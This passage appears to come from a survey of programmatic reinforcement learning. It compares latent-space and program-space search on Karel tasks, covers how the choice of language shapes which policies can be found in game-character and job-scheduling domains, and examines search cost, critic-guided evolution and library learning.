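A meta-policy that outputs 256 numbers at a time is hard to train, so Liu and colleagues compressed the vectors to 64 numbers. They also dropped the second loss, which slowed training and brought no significant gain in their experiments. They trained on a million programs instead of 50,000, after filtering out those that repeat themselves, contain actions that cancel each other out, or leave everything as it was at the start.

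HPRL scored 1.00 on all six of the original Karel tasks, though better training programs account for some of its improvement over LEAPS. When Liu and colleagues trained LEAPS on the programs they used for HPRL, its score on Harvester rose from 0.45 to 0.82. Its score on CleanHouse rose only from 0.18 to 0.28, so HPRL's ability to compose programs probably mattered more there.

In a direct test of length, both methods had to reproduce the behaviour of long sequences of actions, with 1 as a perfect score. HPRL was limited to five programs.

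| Length of target program | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAPS | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| HPRL | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

At length 100, HPRL does twice as well as LEAPS but still reproduces only about a quarter of the behaviour.

It is also unclear whether HPRL's policy is the combined program alone or includes the neural network that chose its parts. A Karel program has five true-or-false perceptions, while the meta-policy takes the grid itself as input each time it picks a program, so it might pick different programs on another grid. Getting the reported performance on new grids might therefore require keeping the network, and the combined program would then be a record of what the network chose on one occasion.

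### Hill climbing on syntax trees

Carvalho and colleagues asked whether any of this learning was necessary. A search through vectors still has to decode each one and run the resulting program, and a small change to the vector can still change the return abruptly. They suspected that the latent space was no easier to search than the programs themselves, and tested this by comparing latent-space search with one of the simplest search methods.

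Their search alters a program slightly with a mutation operator, which picks a random node of the syntax tree, removes one of the branches below it, and grows a new branch in its place by sampling grammar rules. The sampling probabilities are based on those used to generate the LEAPS training programs. A statement becomes a sequence of two statements with probability 0.5, a single action with probability 0.2 and a `while` loop with probability 0.15. An action is `move` half the time and `pickMarker` a tenth of the time. If the result is too large (more than 45 symbols, for instance), the operator tries again. Researchers had already used this kind of mutation to find strategies for games with several players.

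Here is one mutation of the program "if markersPresent then pickMarker, move". The operator has removed `move` and grown `move; pickMarker` in its place.

```
Before                       After
run                          run
└── if                       └── if
    ├── markersPresent           ├── markersPresent
    └── ;                        └── ;
        ├── pickMarker               ├── pickMarker
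        └── move                     └── ;

├── move

└── pickMarker
```

Once `move` is removed, the chance of growing this branch is 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.5) × (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.001. In Harvester, where every cell starts with a marker, the new program collects two markers instead of one if there is no wall ahead. A different branch, `while frontIsClear: move`, is nearly seven times as likely, but with it the robot would still collect only one marker.

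Hill climbing uses the operator as follows:

1. Sample a random program from the grammar.
2. Generate 250 mutations of it, run them all, and find the one with the highest return.
3. If that return is higher than the current program's, move to the new program and repeat step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and start again from a new random program if any of the budget is left.

The search would accept the mutation shown above and ignore the one with the loop, because the loop doesn't raise the return on its own. Some useful edits are also very unlikely. Changing `if` to `while` in the original program would let the robot clear the rest of its row, but the operator can't change only the keyword. It has to remove the whole statement and generate the new one from scratch, which has a probability of about 1 in 74,000.

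### Results on the ten Karel tasks

Carvalho and colleagues allowed hill climbing up to a million program evaluations per run, where each evaluation averages the return over 16 starting states. They also tested cross-entropy beam search (CEBS), a stronger search of the latent space. It keeps the 16 best vectors at each step and generates four neighbours from each, so it never averages vectors.

The figures for hill climbing and CEBS are means over 32 seeds. Those for LEAPS and HPRL come from the earlier papers, which used five seeds.

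| Task | LEAPS | HPRL | CEBS | Hill climbing on programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FourCorners | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CleanHouse | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DoorKey | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| OneStroke | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
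| Seeder | 0.51 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Snake | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

(For Snake, Liu and colleagues themselves report 0.21 for LEAPS and 0.28 for HPRL, which makes no difference to the ranking.)

Hill climbing in program space matched or beat every latent-space method on every task, without training a network. Counting evaluations also understates its speed, because producing one neighbour took 0.0021 seconds on average in program space and 0.0293 seconds in the latent space. At those rates, producing a million neighbours takes 35 minutes in program space and about eight hours in the latent space, not counting the time to run them.

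However, CEBS searches a latent space of the kind LEAPS uses, and it tied with hill climbing on seven of the ten tasks. On CleanHouse it scored 1.00, while LEAPS had scored 0.18. These two scores come from separate studies, so the budgets may differ, but Carvalho and colleagues also compared CEBS directly with the cross-entropy method. Starting from 1,000 random vectors with the same neighbourhood size, CEBS was more likely to reach high returns on Harvester, DoorKey, OneStroke and Seeder. Much of LEAPS's weakness therefore seems to come from how it searches its space. The evidence against the space itself comes mainly from DoorKey, Snake and, by a smaller margin, OneStroke.

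On DoorKey, the latent-space methods usually learned to pick up the marker, which gives a reward of 0.5, but got no further reward. Improving on 0.5 takes several coordinated changes to the program, and making only some of them adds no reward. Some hill-climbing runs did improve on it, although hill climbing has no special way of handling this problem either.

The latent space also seems able to produce tidier programs, at least sometimes. Carvalho and colleagues print one high-scoring program per method for several tasks, and both of these score 1.00 on Seeder, where the robot has to put a marker in every cell:

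```
# CEBS, latent space
while noMarkersPresent:
    putMarker; move; move
    while markersPresent:
        turnRight; move

# Hill climbing, program space
turnLeft
while noMarkersPresent:
    putMarker
    repeat 10: move
    repeat 5:
        while markersPresent:
            turnLeft; move; turnRight
        pickMarker
while frontIsClear: turnLeft
```

The second program contains code with no purpose. The robot is on an empty square when the program reaches `pickMarker`, so there is nothing to pick up and the other four repetitions change nothing. One pair of programs is weak evidence, but nothing in hill climbing removes such code, because it doesn't lower the return.

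### Does similar behaviour make a space easier to search?

LEAPS trains its latent space so that neighbouring vectors decode to programs that behave alike. Carvalho and colleagues tested how well ordinary mutation also preserves a program's behaviour. They applied between one and ten mutations to each of 1,000 random programs, then compared the original and mutated programs on 32 random maps unrelated to the tasks. They measured similarity as the number of actions the two runs share before they first differ, divided by the length of the longer run. If one program moves, moves and turns left, and the other moves, moves, turns right and moves again, the similarity is 2/4.

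Program space scored about as well as the latent space, without being trained to. The latent space scored higher when its steps were very small (noise with a standard deviation of 0.1), but those steps were also more likely to decode to the same program. A step that leaves the program unchanged counts as perfectly smooth on this measure but does not advance the search.

So the behaviour losses optimize a property that mutation already provides without training, and a space can have that property without being easy to search. This is not very surprising in hindsight, since two similar DoorKey programs can have very different returns.

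### How often does a climb succeed?

Carvalho and colleagues then ran the same algorithm, hill climbing, in both spaces, with 250 neighbours per step. In the latent space, a neighbour is the current vector plus random noise. They measured the convergence rate, the probability that a climb from a random start finds a program with at least a given return:

$$C(g_{\text{target}}) = \Pr\left[g_{\text{search}}(\rho_0) \ge g_{\text{target}}\right],$$

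where $\rho_0$ is the random starting program and $g_{\text{search}}(\rho_0)$ is the best return found on the climb. If 300 climbs out of 10,000 reach a return of 0.5, then $C(0.5) = 0.03$. Plotting $C$ against the target gives a curve that falls as the target rises, and a higher curve means the space is friendlier to search.

The curve for each task was estimated from 10,000 random starts. Program space was never worse than the latent space, and it was much better on many tasks, including some where both kinds of search had eventually scored 1.00. It also did better with 10 or 1,000 neighbours per step. Hill climbing on programs did about as well when its first program came from the latent space, so better starting points don't explain the difference.

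Even in program space, climbs rarely passed 0.5 on DoorKey or Snake. But a search that restarts can succeed even if most of its climbs fail. A million evaluations allow 4,000 steps of 250 neighbours each, or 400 climbs of ten steps each. If one climb in a hundred succeeds, the chance that at least one of the 400 does is $1 - 0.99^{400}$, or about 98 percent.

None of the 10,000 climbs in the latent space got past 0.5 on DoorKey, although the space contains better programs. Carvalho and colleagues encoded the DoorKey program that scores 0.9375 as a vector, and the decoder turned it into the near-copy that walks off without the marker and scores −0.5. But a climb from that vector, with 1,000 neighbours per step, found a program that scores 0.72. The best program that CEBS found on DoorKey scored 0.69, so a latent search can occasionally get past 0.5 without starting from the vector of a known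 good program.

### Would a better latent space do better?

Carvalho and colleagues suggest that a latent space could help by compressing the language, which leaves fewer programs to search, or by arranging programs so that the return guides the search towards good ones. They conclude that the existing spaces lack one or both of these properties. Their convergence curves measure the second property directly, but the paper offers no comparable measurement of the first.

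HPRL's results give some idea of how compression affects performance. With 64 numbers per vector, its networks could rebuild 97.8 percent of programs exactly, and it scored 1.00 on CleanHouse. With 16 numbers, they could rebuild 81.7 percent, and the score fell to 0.47. Going from 64 numbers to 256 did not improve the scores. So the space can be shrunk somewhat without lowering the scores, but shrinking it too far seems to remove useful programs.

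The convergence curves show that hill climbing in the latent space gets stuck more often, but not why. One plausible reason is that mutation copies everything outside the altered branch exactly, whereas the decoder generates the whole program again from a slightly different vector. Mutation can therefore preserve a good first half of a DoorKey program, while the decoder might change it at any step, as it did when it dropped the crucial `pickMarker`.

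Another limitation of the latent space is that it depends on the environment in which its training programs ran. Carvalho and colleagues made a stricter version of Karel in which an invalid action, such as walking into a wall, ends the episode. In this version, searching program space outperformed searching the latent space by a wider margin. They suspect this is because the latent space was trained on behaviour from ordinary Karel and didn't generalize to the stricter version, whereas program space isn't learned.

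In *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared searches in the two spaces on DoorKey and CleanHouse, this time starting both from the same programs, written by the language model GPT-4. Hill climbing on programs again did better than the latent-space searches, which included the cross-entropy method, CEBS and hill climbing. One of the researchers, Shao-Hua Sun, had also co-written the papers on LEAPS and HPRL.

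All of these experiments use Karel, whose grammar is small enough that random sampling finds decent programs fairly often. In a language where nearly every random program is useless, a space trained on good programs might have a bigger advantage. The experiments also cover only one family of latent spaces, trained without using any task's return. They are good evidence that LEAPS and HPRL don't make the Karel search easier, but much weaker evidence against learning a search space in general.

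### A transformer that writes programs

*Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to write the program directly, one grammar rule at a time. It treats writing the program as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the unfinished program, and an action applies a rule to one of its nonterminals. The reward is zero until the program is complete, and then it equals the program's return on the task.

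Krishnan and colleagues use a decision transformer, a version of the architecture behind large language models. It learns to predict the next choice from recorded sequences that pair each choice with the return that followed. To generate a good program, they specify a high return and sample from the choices the network predicts for it, blocking any that would break the grammar. They train the network on the 50,000 LEAPS programs, so it learns from a fixed collection rather than by trial and error.

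They compare it with LEAPS on the six original Karel tasks. Each return is an average over ten starting states, and the highest possible return is 1.1.

| Task | LEAPS, return | Transformer, return | LEAPS, programs explored | Transformer, programs explored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanHouse | 0.16 | 0.23 | 3,627 | 59 |
| FourCorners | 0.35 | 0.35 | 9,872 | 55 |
| Harvester | 0.61 | 0.66 | 11,708 | 28 |
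| Maze | 0.97 | 1.0 | 295 | 63 |
| StairClimber | 0.74 | 1.1 | 298 | 49 |
| TopOff | 0.80 | 0.66 | 30,278 | 63 |

Krishnan and colleagues conclude that the transformer is competitive with LEAPS and much more sample efficient. The returns support the first claim, though not strongly, because the LEAPS score on StairClimber has a standard deviation of 0.49 and the paper gives no deviations for the transformer.

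The claim about efficiency depends on which programs are counted. The transformer explored between 5 and 480 times fewer programs than LEAPS, but that count covers only the programs it wrote after training. To learn which choices lead to high returns on a task, it needs the returns of its training programs on that task, and running all 50,000 would take more evaluations than LEAPS used on any of the six tasks. LEAPS trains on the same collection, but only once for all tasks, and it never needs the programs' returns.

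The paper also doesn't report the best return among the training programs, so it is hard to say how much the transformer improves on them. Random sampling can be enough on the easier tasks, since the best of 1,000 random programs from Liu, Hu and colleagues' latent space scored 1.00 on both StairClimber and Maze. Krishnan and colleagues don't compare the transformer with HPRL or hill climbing either, both of which had scored 1.00 on all six tasks. Hill climbing had up to a million evaluations, and they don't test the transformer with a budget that large.

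## How does the choice of language decide which policies can be found?

Every search described so far works in a language chosen beforehand. Adding rules to a language cannot make its best program worse, since all the old programs remain. But the search then has many more programs to consider, and with the same budget it may find a worse one. Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024) describe language design as a compromise in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning: Navigating Gridworlds*. The language should be rich enough to express optimal policies, yet simple enough that people can read and verify the programs and a computer can learn them.

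### Counting programs

Consider a small language in which a program is either an action or "if b then E else E", where each E is another program. With $A$ actions and $B$ conditions, the number of programs of depth at most $d$ is

$$N(d) = A + B\cdot N(d-1)^2, \qquad N(0) = A.$$

The square appears because an if-statement has two branches, and each can be any program of depth up to $d-1$.

Karel has five actions and ten conditions (five perceptions and their negations). Only eight of the conditions differ in meaning, because `noMarkersPresent` means the same as `not markersPresent`. Dropping the negations leaves four conditions and loses no behaviour, because in this language "if not b then E else F" does the same as "if b then F else E".

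| Depth | 10 conditions | 8 conditions | 4 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 255 | 205 | 105 |
| 2 | 650,255 | 336,205 | 44,105 |
| 3 | 4.2 trillion | 0.9 trillion | 7.8 billion |

Hill climbing had a million evaluations on each Karel task, enough to cover about one in four million of the 4.2 trillion programs in the bottom left cell. But most of those programs are duplicates. Karel's perceptions amount to four independent facts, so the robot can face 16 different observations, and there are 5¹⁶, or about 153 billion, ways to assign one of five actions to each. On average, there are more than 27 programs for every possible behaviour. A designer can therefore shrink the search a great deal by removing duplicates before having to give up any policies.

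### What the designer has to decide

Perceptions determine which situations a policy can treat differently. If two squares look the same to Karel's robot, a program without memory must do the same thing on both. Another perception, such as whether there is a marker on the square ahead, would let the program tell some of these squares apart, but adding it and its negation would raise the number of programs at depth three from 4.2 trillion to 15 trillion.

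Control flow has an even larger effect. Restricting the ten-condition version to a single chain of conditions, as Hu and colleagues do in DiPRL, would leave only 637,755 programs of depth up to three. It would also exclude some simple policies, such as one that checks for a marker if the way ahead is clear and for a wall on the robot's left if it isn't, and takes a different action in each of the four cases. No chain of single tests can express that policy, however long it is. DiPRL's chains are more flexible because their conditions are weighted sums of many readings.

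Counting the programs is pointless because even one condition with these real-valued weights allows infinitely many. The designer can either add a method for fitting the numbers or leave them out of the language. The two languages described below each take a different one of these approaches.

A higher-order operator, such as `fold` in the racing language, takes a piece of program as input and applies it many times. With such operators, a shallow program can express behaviour that would otherwise need a deep one.

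A depth limit is the crudest way to restrict the search. In the counting example, each extra level roughly squares the number of programs, so a limit makes the search feasible, but it also rules out every policy that needs more conditions than the limit allows.

Finally, the designer chooses how likely a random sample is to use each grammar rule. The Karel mutation operator picks `move` for half of its actions. Three actions in a row are then all `move` one time in eight, compared with one in 125 if all five actions were equally likely. These probabilities don't change which programs can be produced, but they affect how quickly the search finds them. Liu and colleagues point out that LEAPS inherits a similar bias from its training programs.

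### How large does an optimal program have to be?

A language might be able to express an optimal policy only with a program too large to find or read. Shabadi and colleagues give one of the few formal results on this. In their environments, an agent moves in a square divided into convex regions. Each region allows only certain directions, such as right, up and anything in between. The agent must reach a target region in as few moves as possible, where a move is a straight line within one region.

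One might try a policy that assigns a direction to each region. This fails in an example where the shortest path crosses the same triangle twice, going right the first time and left the second. The agent has to remember which crossing it is on. The language that Shabadi and colleagues propose provides this memory through loops:

```
do:
    from edge A: head for edge B, as close as possible to point p
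    from edge B: head for edge C, as close as possible to point q
until the agent reaches edge e
```

A program is a sequence of these loops. In another example, the agent spirals in towards the target through four surrounding regions. One loop with four `from` instructions is enough, however many turns the spiral has.

The main theorem states that if the agent can reach the target at all, some optimal program has a size of at most $O(R^4)$, where $R$ is the number of regions. The regions have at most $R^2$ edges, and the program needs at most one loop for each edge the path reaches for the first time. The $m$-th loop needs at most $12m$ instructions, because it deals only with edges reached so far. Adding these up gives

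$$\sum_{m=1}^{R^2} 12m = 6R^2(R^2+1).$$

For the five regions of the spiral, the bound is 3,900 instructions, while the actual program lists five targets. The bound is very loose, but it depends only on the number of regions, not on how many moves the agent makes. It assumes that the exact coordinates in each instruction take constant storage, which Shabadi and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

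The theorem is about whether a program exists. The algorithm that builds the program works backwards from the target, using a complete map of an environment without randomness, so it doesn't learn from rewards. In three dimensions, no algorithm can decide in general whether the target is reachable. Shabadi and colleagues leave open whether much smaller programs could be nearly optimal. That question matters more in practice, because a nearly optimal program would be good enough for most searches.

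### A language for game characters

Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, designed a single language for 14 games with continuous movement, including chasing, hiding, dodgeball and football. At each step, the program chooses a direction to turn towards, whether to move forward and whether to press a "use" button. The character senses its surroundings mainly by raycasting, which measures the distance to the first obstacle in a given direction. This is the core of the grammar, slightly simplified:

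```
action   := go vector | goto object | use | if boolean action action
boolean  := float < float | object == object | aligned vector vector
float    := 2.5 | x2 float | float * float | distance object object
              | alignment vector vector | raydist vector
vector   := #0 | dir object | left vector | right vector | to object
              | from object | vector - vector | maxDirection float
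```

Each game adds a few sensors of its own. The only number in the language is 2.5, which `x2` can double. The most unusual operator, `maxDirection`, finds the direction that gives an expression its highest value. Inside the expression, `#0` stands for the direction being tested, so `maxDirection (raydist #0)` is the direction with the most free space.

One program for Pathfinding, in which a character has to get round obstacles to a goal, is equivalent to this:

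```
if 2.5 < 2*raydist(dir self) or distance(self, goal) < 2*raydist(to goal):
    goto goal
else:
    go maxDirection( raydist(#0) * alignment(#0, to goal)
                     * alignment(#0, right(to goal) - from goal) )
```

The character heads straight for the goal if it has more than 1.25 units of free space ahead or if the first half of the line to the goal is clear. Otherwise it picks the direction with the highest product of free distance, alignment with the goal, and alignment with a diagonal to the right of the goal. The table is based on the assumptions that alignment is the cosine of the angle between two directions and that the diagonal is at 45 degrees.

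| Direction | Free distance | Alignment with goal | Alignment with diagonal | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at the goal | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 45° to the right | 4 | 0.71 | 1 | 2.83 |
| 90° to the right | 9 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

The character goes 45 degrees to the right, although there is more room at 90 degrees. It has no map or memory. Gumin and colleagues saw it escape from narrow dead ends but say it may fail in wider ones, where it would have to move away from the goal for a while.

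Their search works from the bottom up, combining the smallest expressions into larger ones and running every complete program in the game. Types rule out meaningless expressions, such as the distance between two numbers. The search also discards every expression that matches an antipattern, a banned form such as `if (not b) A B`. Discarding an expression also rules out every larger expression that would have contained it.

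Gumin and colleagues illustrate the effect with a toy grammar, `E := x | f(E, E)`. It has 1, 2, 5, 26 and 677 expressions for maximum depths from 0 to 4. If an antipattern bans any `f` whose second input is another `f`, the numbers become 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Program synthesizers usually remove duplicates by checking whether two expressions give the same outputs on a fixed list of inputs. This check is not possible here, because a policy's inputs depend on its own earlier actions.

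Some of the dozens of antipatterns remove only exact duplicates, such as double negations, but others remove real behaviour. For example, one bans measuring distances from an object that a character is holding, on the grounds that the distance from the character is usually good enough.

Gumin and colleagues compared their enumeration with a coding agent (OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5) that wrote programs in the same language. They also tried agentic sketching, in which the agent writes a program with a hole and the enumerator finds the best way to fill it. Each search had 20 minutes per game. They also trained neural networks with PPO for 100 million frames, which took 140 minutes per game on average. A policy's score is its worst result over 5 to 50 random levels.

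| Game | Enumeration | Coding agent | Agentic sketching | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ButtonCats | 21 | 17 | 24 | 157 |
| Chase | 6 | 2 | 8 | 35 |
| Dodgeball | 12 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Hide | 1,747 | 1,675 | 1,858 | 581 |
| Lawnmower | 57 | 52 | 60 | 66 |
| MouseCats | 1,088 | 758 | 1,572 | 595 |
| Pathfinding | 5 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

When scores were scaled so that enumeration got 1.00 in each game, the coding agent averaged 0.76 over all 14 games and agentic sketching averaged 1.23. Enumeration ran on a laptop processor and tested about two million programs per game, while the coding agent tested 539. In a language this compact, nearly exhaustive search worked better than having the agent reason about which programs to try. But enumeration only reached expressions of 10 to 30 symbols, a limit that agentic sketching overcame by using larger outlines written by the agent.

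PPO has the highest average, but mostly because of ButtonCats and Chase. Agentic sketching beats it in ten games, ties in one and loses in three. On ButtonCats, the programs and the network both circle the button and keep pressing it. The language doesn't allow a program to press as often as the network, so the grammar limits the score rather than the search.

Scoring by the worst level probably favours the programs, because the searches select for that score directly, whereas PPO trains for the average. In MouseCats the network's average score is 3,031, about five times its worst.

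### A language for job scheduling

In job shop scheduling, each job is a series of operations, each operation needs a particular machine for a known time, and the aim is to finish everything as early as possible. Factories often use simple dispatching rules to decide which job a free machine should take next. *Scheduling That Speaks* builds its language from five of these rules, which pick the job that arrived first (FIFO) or the job with the shortest next operation (SPT), the most operations left (MOR), the most work left (MWR), or the fewest operations left (LOR).

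```
E := rule | if B then E else E
B := w0 + w1*LD + w2*AM + w3*AO + w4*JD + w5*ST > 0
```

The perceptions are summaries of the shop floor. AM is the share of machines that are free and AO is the share of operations that could start now. LD, JD and ST measure how uneven the machine loads, the remaining job times and the remaining operation times are. One of the resulting programs is:

```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0: MWR
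else if -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0: LOR
else: SPT
```

Suppose LD, AM and JD are 0.5, AO is 0.2 and ST is 0.9. The first sum is −0.86 and the second is +0.19, so the program applies LOR. If the share of free machines falls to 0.3, the second sum drops to −0.14 and the program switches to SPT. If instead ST falls to 0.3, the first sum rises to +0.24 and the program uses MWR.

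The search method, ProRL, needs no oracle. In each round it makes ten mutated copies of the current program, fits the weights in each by Bayesian optimization with 20 iterations, and keeps the best program, which may be the current one. The table below shows how much longer the schedules were than the best known ones. The PPO network had the same five summaries as inputs and the same five rules as actions. CP-SAT is a conventional solver, run with a time limit of one hour per problem.

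| Jobs × machines | CP-SAT | Best single rule | PPO | ProRL, 100 episodes | ProRL, 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 0.02% | 17.71% | 16.96% | 13.57% | 9.14% |
| 30 × 20 | 2.80% | 23.44% | 20.83% | 19.18% | 14.87% |
| 50 × 15 | 0.00% | 15.48% | 13.95% | 9.95% | 5.81% |
| 100 × 20 | 3.90% | 7.74% | 7.06% | 4.19% | 1.02% |

ProRL beat the single rules and PPO at all of these sizes, but beat CP-SAT only at the largest. The paper attributes PPO's weakness to the reward, which arrives only when the schedule is complete. ProRL is less affected because it scores each program by its final result.

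However, ProRL trains a new program for each scheduling problem and reports its performance on that same problem. Because it makes 10,000 attempts at one set of jobs, it is partly an optimizer that stores its answer as a program. A natural baseline would be the best of 10,000 random sequences of the five rules. At the largest problem size, the paper's random agent is 12.60 percent above the best known schedules, which is worse than the best single rule. That figure is therefore unlikely to be the best of 10,000 random attempts.

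ProRL's language also limits it to schedules that come from switching between five rules. SI GD, a neural method without that restriction, did better than ProRL at six of the eight problem sizes in this benchmark.

*Scheduling That Speaks* also includes a theorem on depth. If the conditions along each path keep shrinking the set of states by a factor $c < 1$, the best program of depth $d$ falls short of the optimal policy by at most

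$$\frac{L_V + L_Q}{1-\gamma}\,c^d,$$

where $L_V$ and $L_Q$ limit how fast the value of a state, and of an action in it, can change between similar states. The optimal policy here is the best one that uses the five summaries and five rules. The bound shrinks exponentially, but slowly when there are many inputs. Halving the range of each of the five summaries just once takes five conditions in a row, and the experiments stop at a depth of four.

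### Learning the building blocks

A designer can choose some of the language's building blocks by hand and let the computer add others. Library learning finds code that recurs in programs that already work, turns it into named functions, and adds these functions to the language.

Adding a function to the language can make useful programs easier to find, but it also enlarges the search. Suppose a library adds "if markersPresent then pickMarker else move" as a sixth action to the ten-condition version of Karel's small language. The counting formula then gives about 1.3 million programs of depth up to two, twice as many as before. Some of them do what previously took a program of depth three, where there were 4.2 trillion candidates. If the new function turns out to be useless, the extra programs only make the search longer.

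Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi (2023), in *Learning of Generalizable and Interpretable Knowledge in Grid-Based Reinforcement Learning Environments*, tried this on a maze and simplified versions of two Atari games, Asterix and Space Invaders. They recorded short stretches of play by trained neural agents and searched for programs that reproduced them exactly, starting with stretches of three actions and moving on to longer ones. One version used DreamCoder, a library-learning system that uses a neural network to guide its search for programs. In another, LibT5, a language model wrote the programs.

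In the maze, DreamCoder extracted 17 functions, one of which builds on seven earlier ones. LibT5 extracted 27, but many were near-duplicates. LibT5 did worse on both Atari games than the same language model without a library. In Space Invaders, it used library functions even where the original primitives would have been simpler. Eberhardinger and colleagues suggest giving complex functions a lower probability, so the prior over grammar rules matters here too. Their programs reproduce at most about 50 steps, while full episodes can last 1,000, so the method doesn't yet produce complete policies.

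Later systems have made library learning more efficient and extended it to other kinds of program. *SkillComposer* (2026) applies it to robot programs that people create with instructions in ordinary language. The agent in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) learns abstractions and reuses them in later tasks. It solved more tasks with less experience than several agents based on language models. The paper calls this a critical step towards removing human engineering, but the agent still needs a text description of the objects in its environment.

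### Has the designer already written the solution?

There is good evidence for the sceptical view that the search only finishes a policy that the designer has already built into the language. The racing search of Verma and colleagues, for example, failed without its sketch. In Dodgeball, a PPO network gets no reward until it picks up a ball, throws it and hits a moving target, and it scored zero. The programs scored up to 12, but their language has names for the ball and the target, which Gumin and colleagues say steers the search towards policies that use both.

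*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* treats a neural network's architecture as a choice of policy class too, with its own biases. But the designer of an ordinary network rarely builds in anything as close to a solution as a PID controller or a dispatching rule.

We can measure how much the search adds to its building blocks. On the 15 × 15 scheduling problems, the best single rule is 17.71 percent above the best known schedules and ProRL is 9.14 percent above them, so combining the rules closes about half of the gap. The PPO network had the same rules and summaries but closed very little of it. The building blocks alone therefore can't explain ProRL's result, although training on the test problem helps.

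Searches also find policies that the designers didn't expect. In ButtonCheese, a mouse earns points by collecting cheese, and pressing a button makes more cheese appear. The enumerator found a program that circles the button until the map is full of cheese, then starts collecting. The coding agent used the same language but missed this strategy. Gumin and colleagues had supplied the sensors and movements the strategy needs, but hadn't specified that the mouse should wait before collecting.

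The objection would apply less to a more general language. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* replaces the PID templates of the racing work with a typed functional language, in which the search has to assemble the controller itself. This makes each search harder, so the method starts from the program it found in the previous search.

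## What does the search cost, and what can local repair fix?

A richer language gives the search more programs to try, and trying one usually means running it in the environment. The number of environment steps is a product of five factors:

$$\text{steps} = S \times K \times F \times R \times T.$$

Here $S$ is the number of search steps and $K$ is the number of candidate programs at each step. $F$ is the number of parameter settings tried for each candidate, $R$ is the number of rollouts per setting, and $T$ is the number of steps in a rollout.

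The table shows this calculation for two methods. The first is the hill climbing that Carvalho and colleagues ran on Karel. The second is a genetic search, which keeps a population of programs and repeatedly mixes and mutates the best ones. *Human-Readable Programs as Actors of Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Critic-Moderated Evolution* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2024) uses it to find programs for an agent that crosses a square room to reach one corner, avoiding a forbidden patch in the middle.

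| Factor | Hill climbing on Karel, full budget | Genetic search, one policy update |
|---|---|---|
| Search steps | 4,000 | 20 |
| Candidates per step | 250 | 50 |
| Parameter settings per candidate | 1 | 1 |
| Rollouts per setting | 16 | 1 |
| Steps per rollout, at most | 10,000 | 50 |
| Total, at most | 160 billion | 50,000 |

The Karel total is a loose upper limit, because many programs finish long before 10,000 actions. If the average run lasted 100 actions, the total would be 1.6 billion.

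TD3, a successor to the DDPG method used to train the racing oracles, is a neural baseline for the room task. Deproost and colleagues found TD3 more sample-efficient than their own improved program search, which trained for only 15,000 environment steps in total. A single update of the plain genetic search can take more than three times as many steps.

### Why the search learns so little from each rollout

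One update of the genetic search can produce 50,000 records of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The search reduces these to 1,000 scores, one per program, and discards the records. A policy gradient method uses every step to estimate how to change the weights. Simple versions then discard the data too, but TD3 stores it and trains on it repeatedly.

A program search can't easily reuse old rollouts. A new program would take different actions and reach different states, so the old rewards don't show what it would earn. A critic, the network that estimates how good an action is in a given state, gets round this because it can learn from data that any policy collected. Deproost and colleagues use two critics in their improved search:

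1. Run the best program so far and store what happens.
2. Train the critics on the stored data.
3. Every 128 steps, take a batch of stored states and adjust the program's actions there, in up to 50 small moves, towards actions the critics rate more highly.
4. Run the genetic search for a program that reproduces the adjusted actions.

Only the first step uses the environment. The search still tries just as many programs, but it scores them on stored states, much as neurally directed program search scores programs on recorded laps. In five runs, this needed about a tenth as many interactions with the environment as the plain genetic search. The paper's results don't support the reduction of "several orders of magnitude" claimed in its conclusion. The method took a lot of computation, with a run of 15,000 steps lasting about eight hours on 40 processor cores. The policies were also imperfect.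 Two of the four programs printed in the paper tend to steer the agent into the forbidden patch.

The number of environment steps matters most when each step is slow or expensive, as on a physical robot. In a fast simulator, a search that wastes steps can still finish first. For example, Gumin and colleagues' enumerator for game characters took a seventh of PPO's training time.

### Neighbours that behave the same

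Some candidates differ from the current program only in their text, so running them is wasted effort. Gumin and colleagues ban many such duplicates with antipatterns. *Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces* (Moraes and Lelis, 2024) changes how the search generates neighbours. It uses MicroRTS, a strategy game in which two players gather resources, train units and fight on a grid.

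They first run an ordinary search on one map and collect every program fragment it comes across. They run each fragment in 400 recorded game states and list the actions it returns. They add a fragment to a library only if no fragment already in it has the same list. On a new map, a mutation inserts a library fragment 80 percent of the time and otherwise generates a random one from the grammar.

To measure the effect, they generated 1,000 neighbours for each of 50 random programs. With ordinary mutation, 19 percent of the neighbours behaved exactly like the original, compared with 1 percent when using library fragments alone. The 80–20 mixture should therefore leave behaviour unchanged in about 5 percent of neighbours, which would save roughly 15 percent of the evaluations.

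The actual advantage seems larger. Given the same number of games, the library search produced much stronger policies than ordinary search on five of six maps. It also beat a search that started from the best program found on the first map, so the earlier experience alone doesn't explain the result. The library probably helps mostly because its fragments come from programs that a search had already been improving, which makes them more useful than random code.

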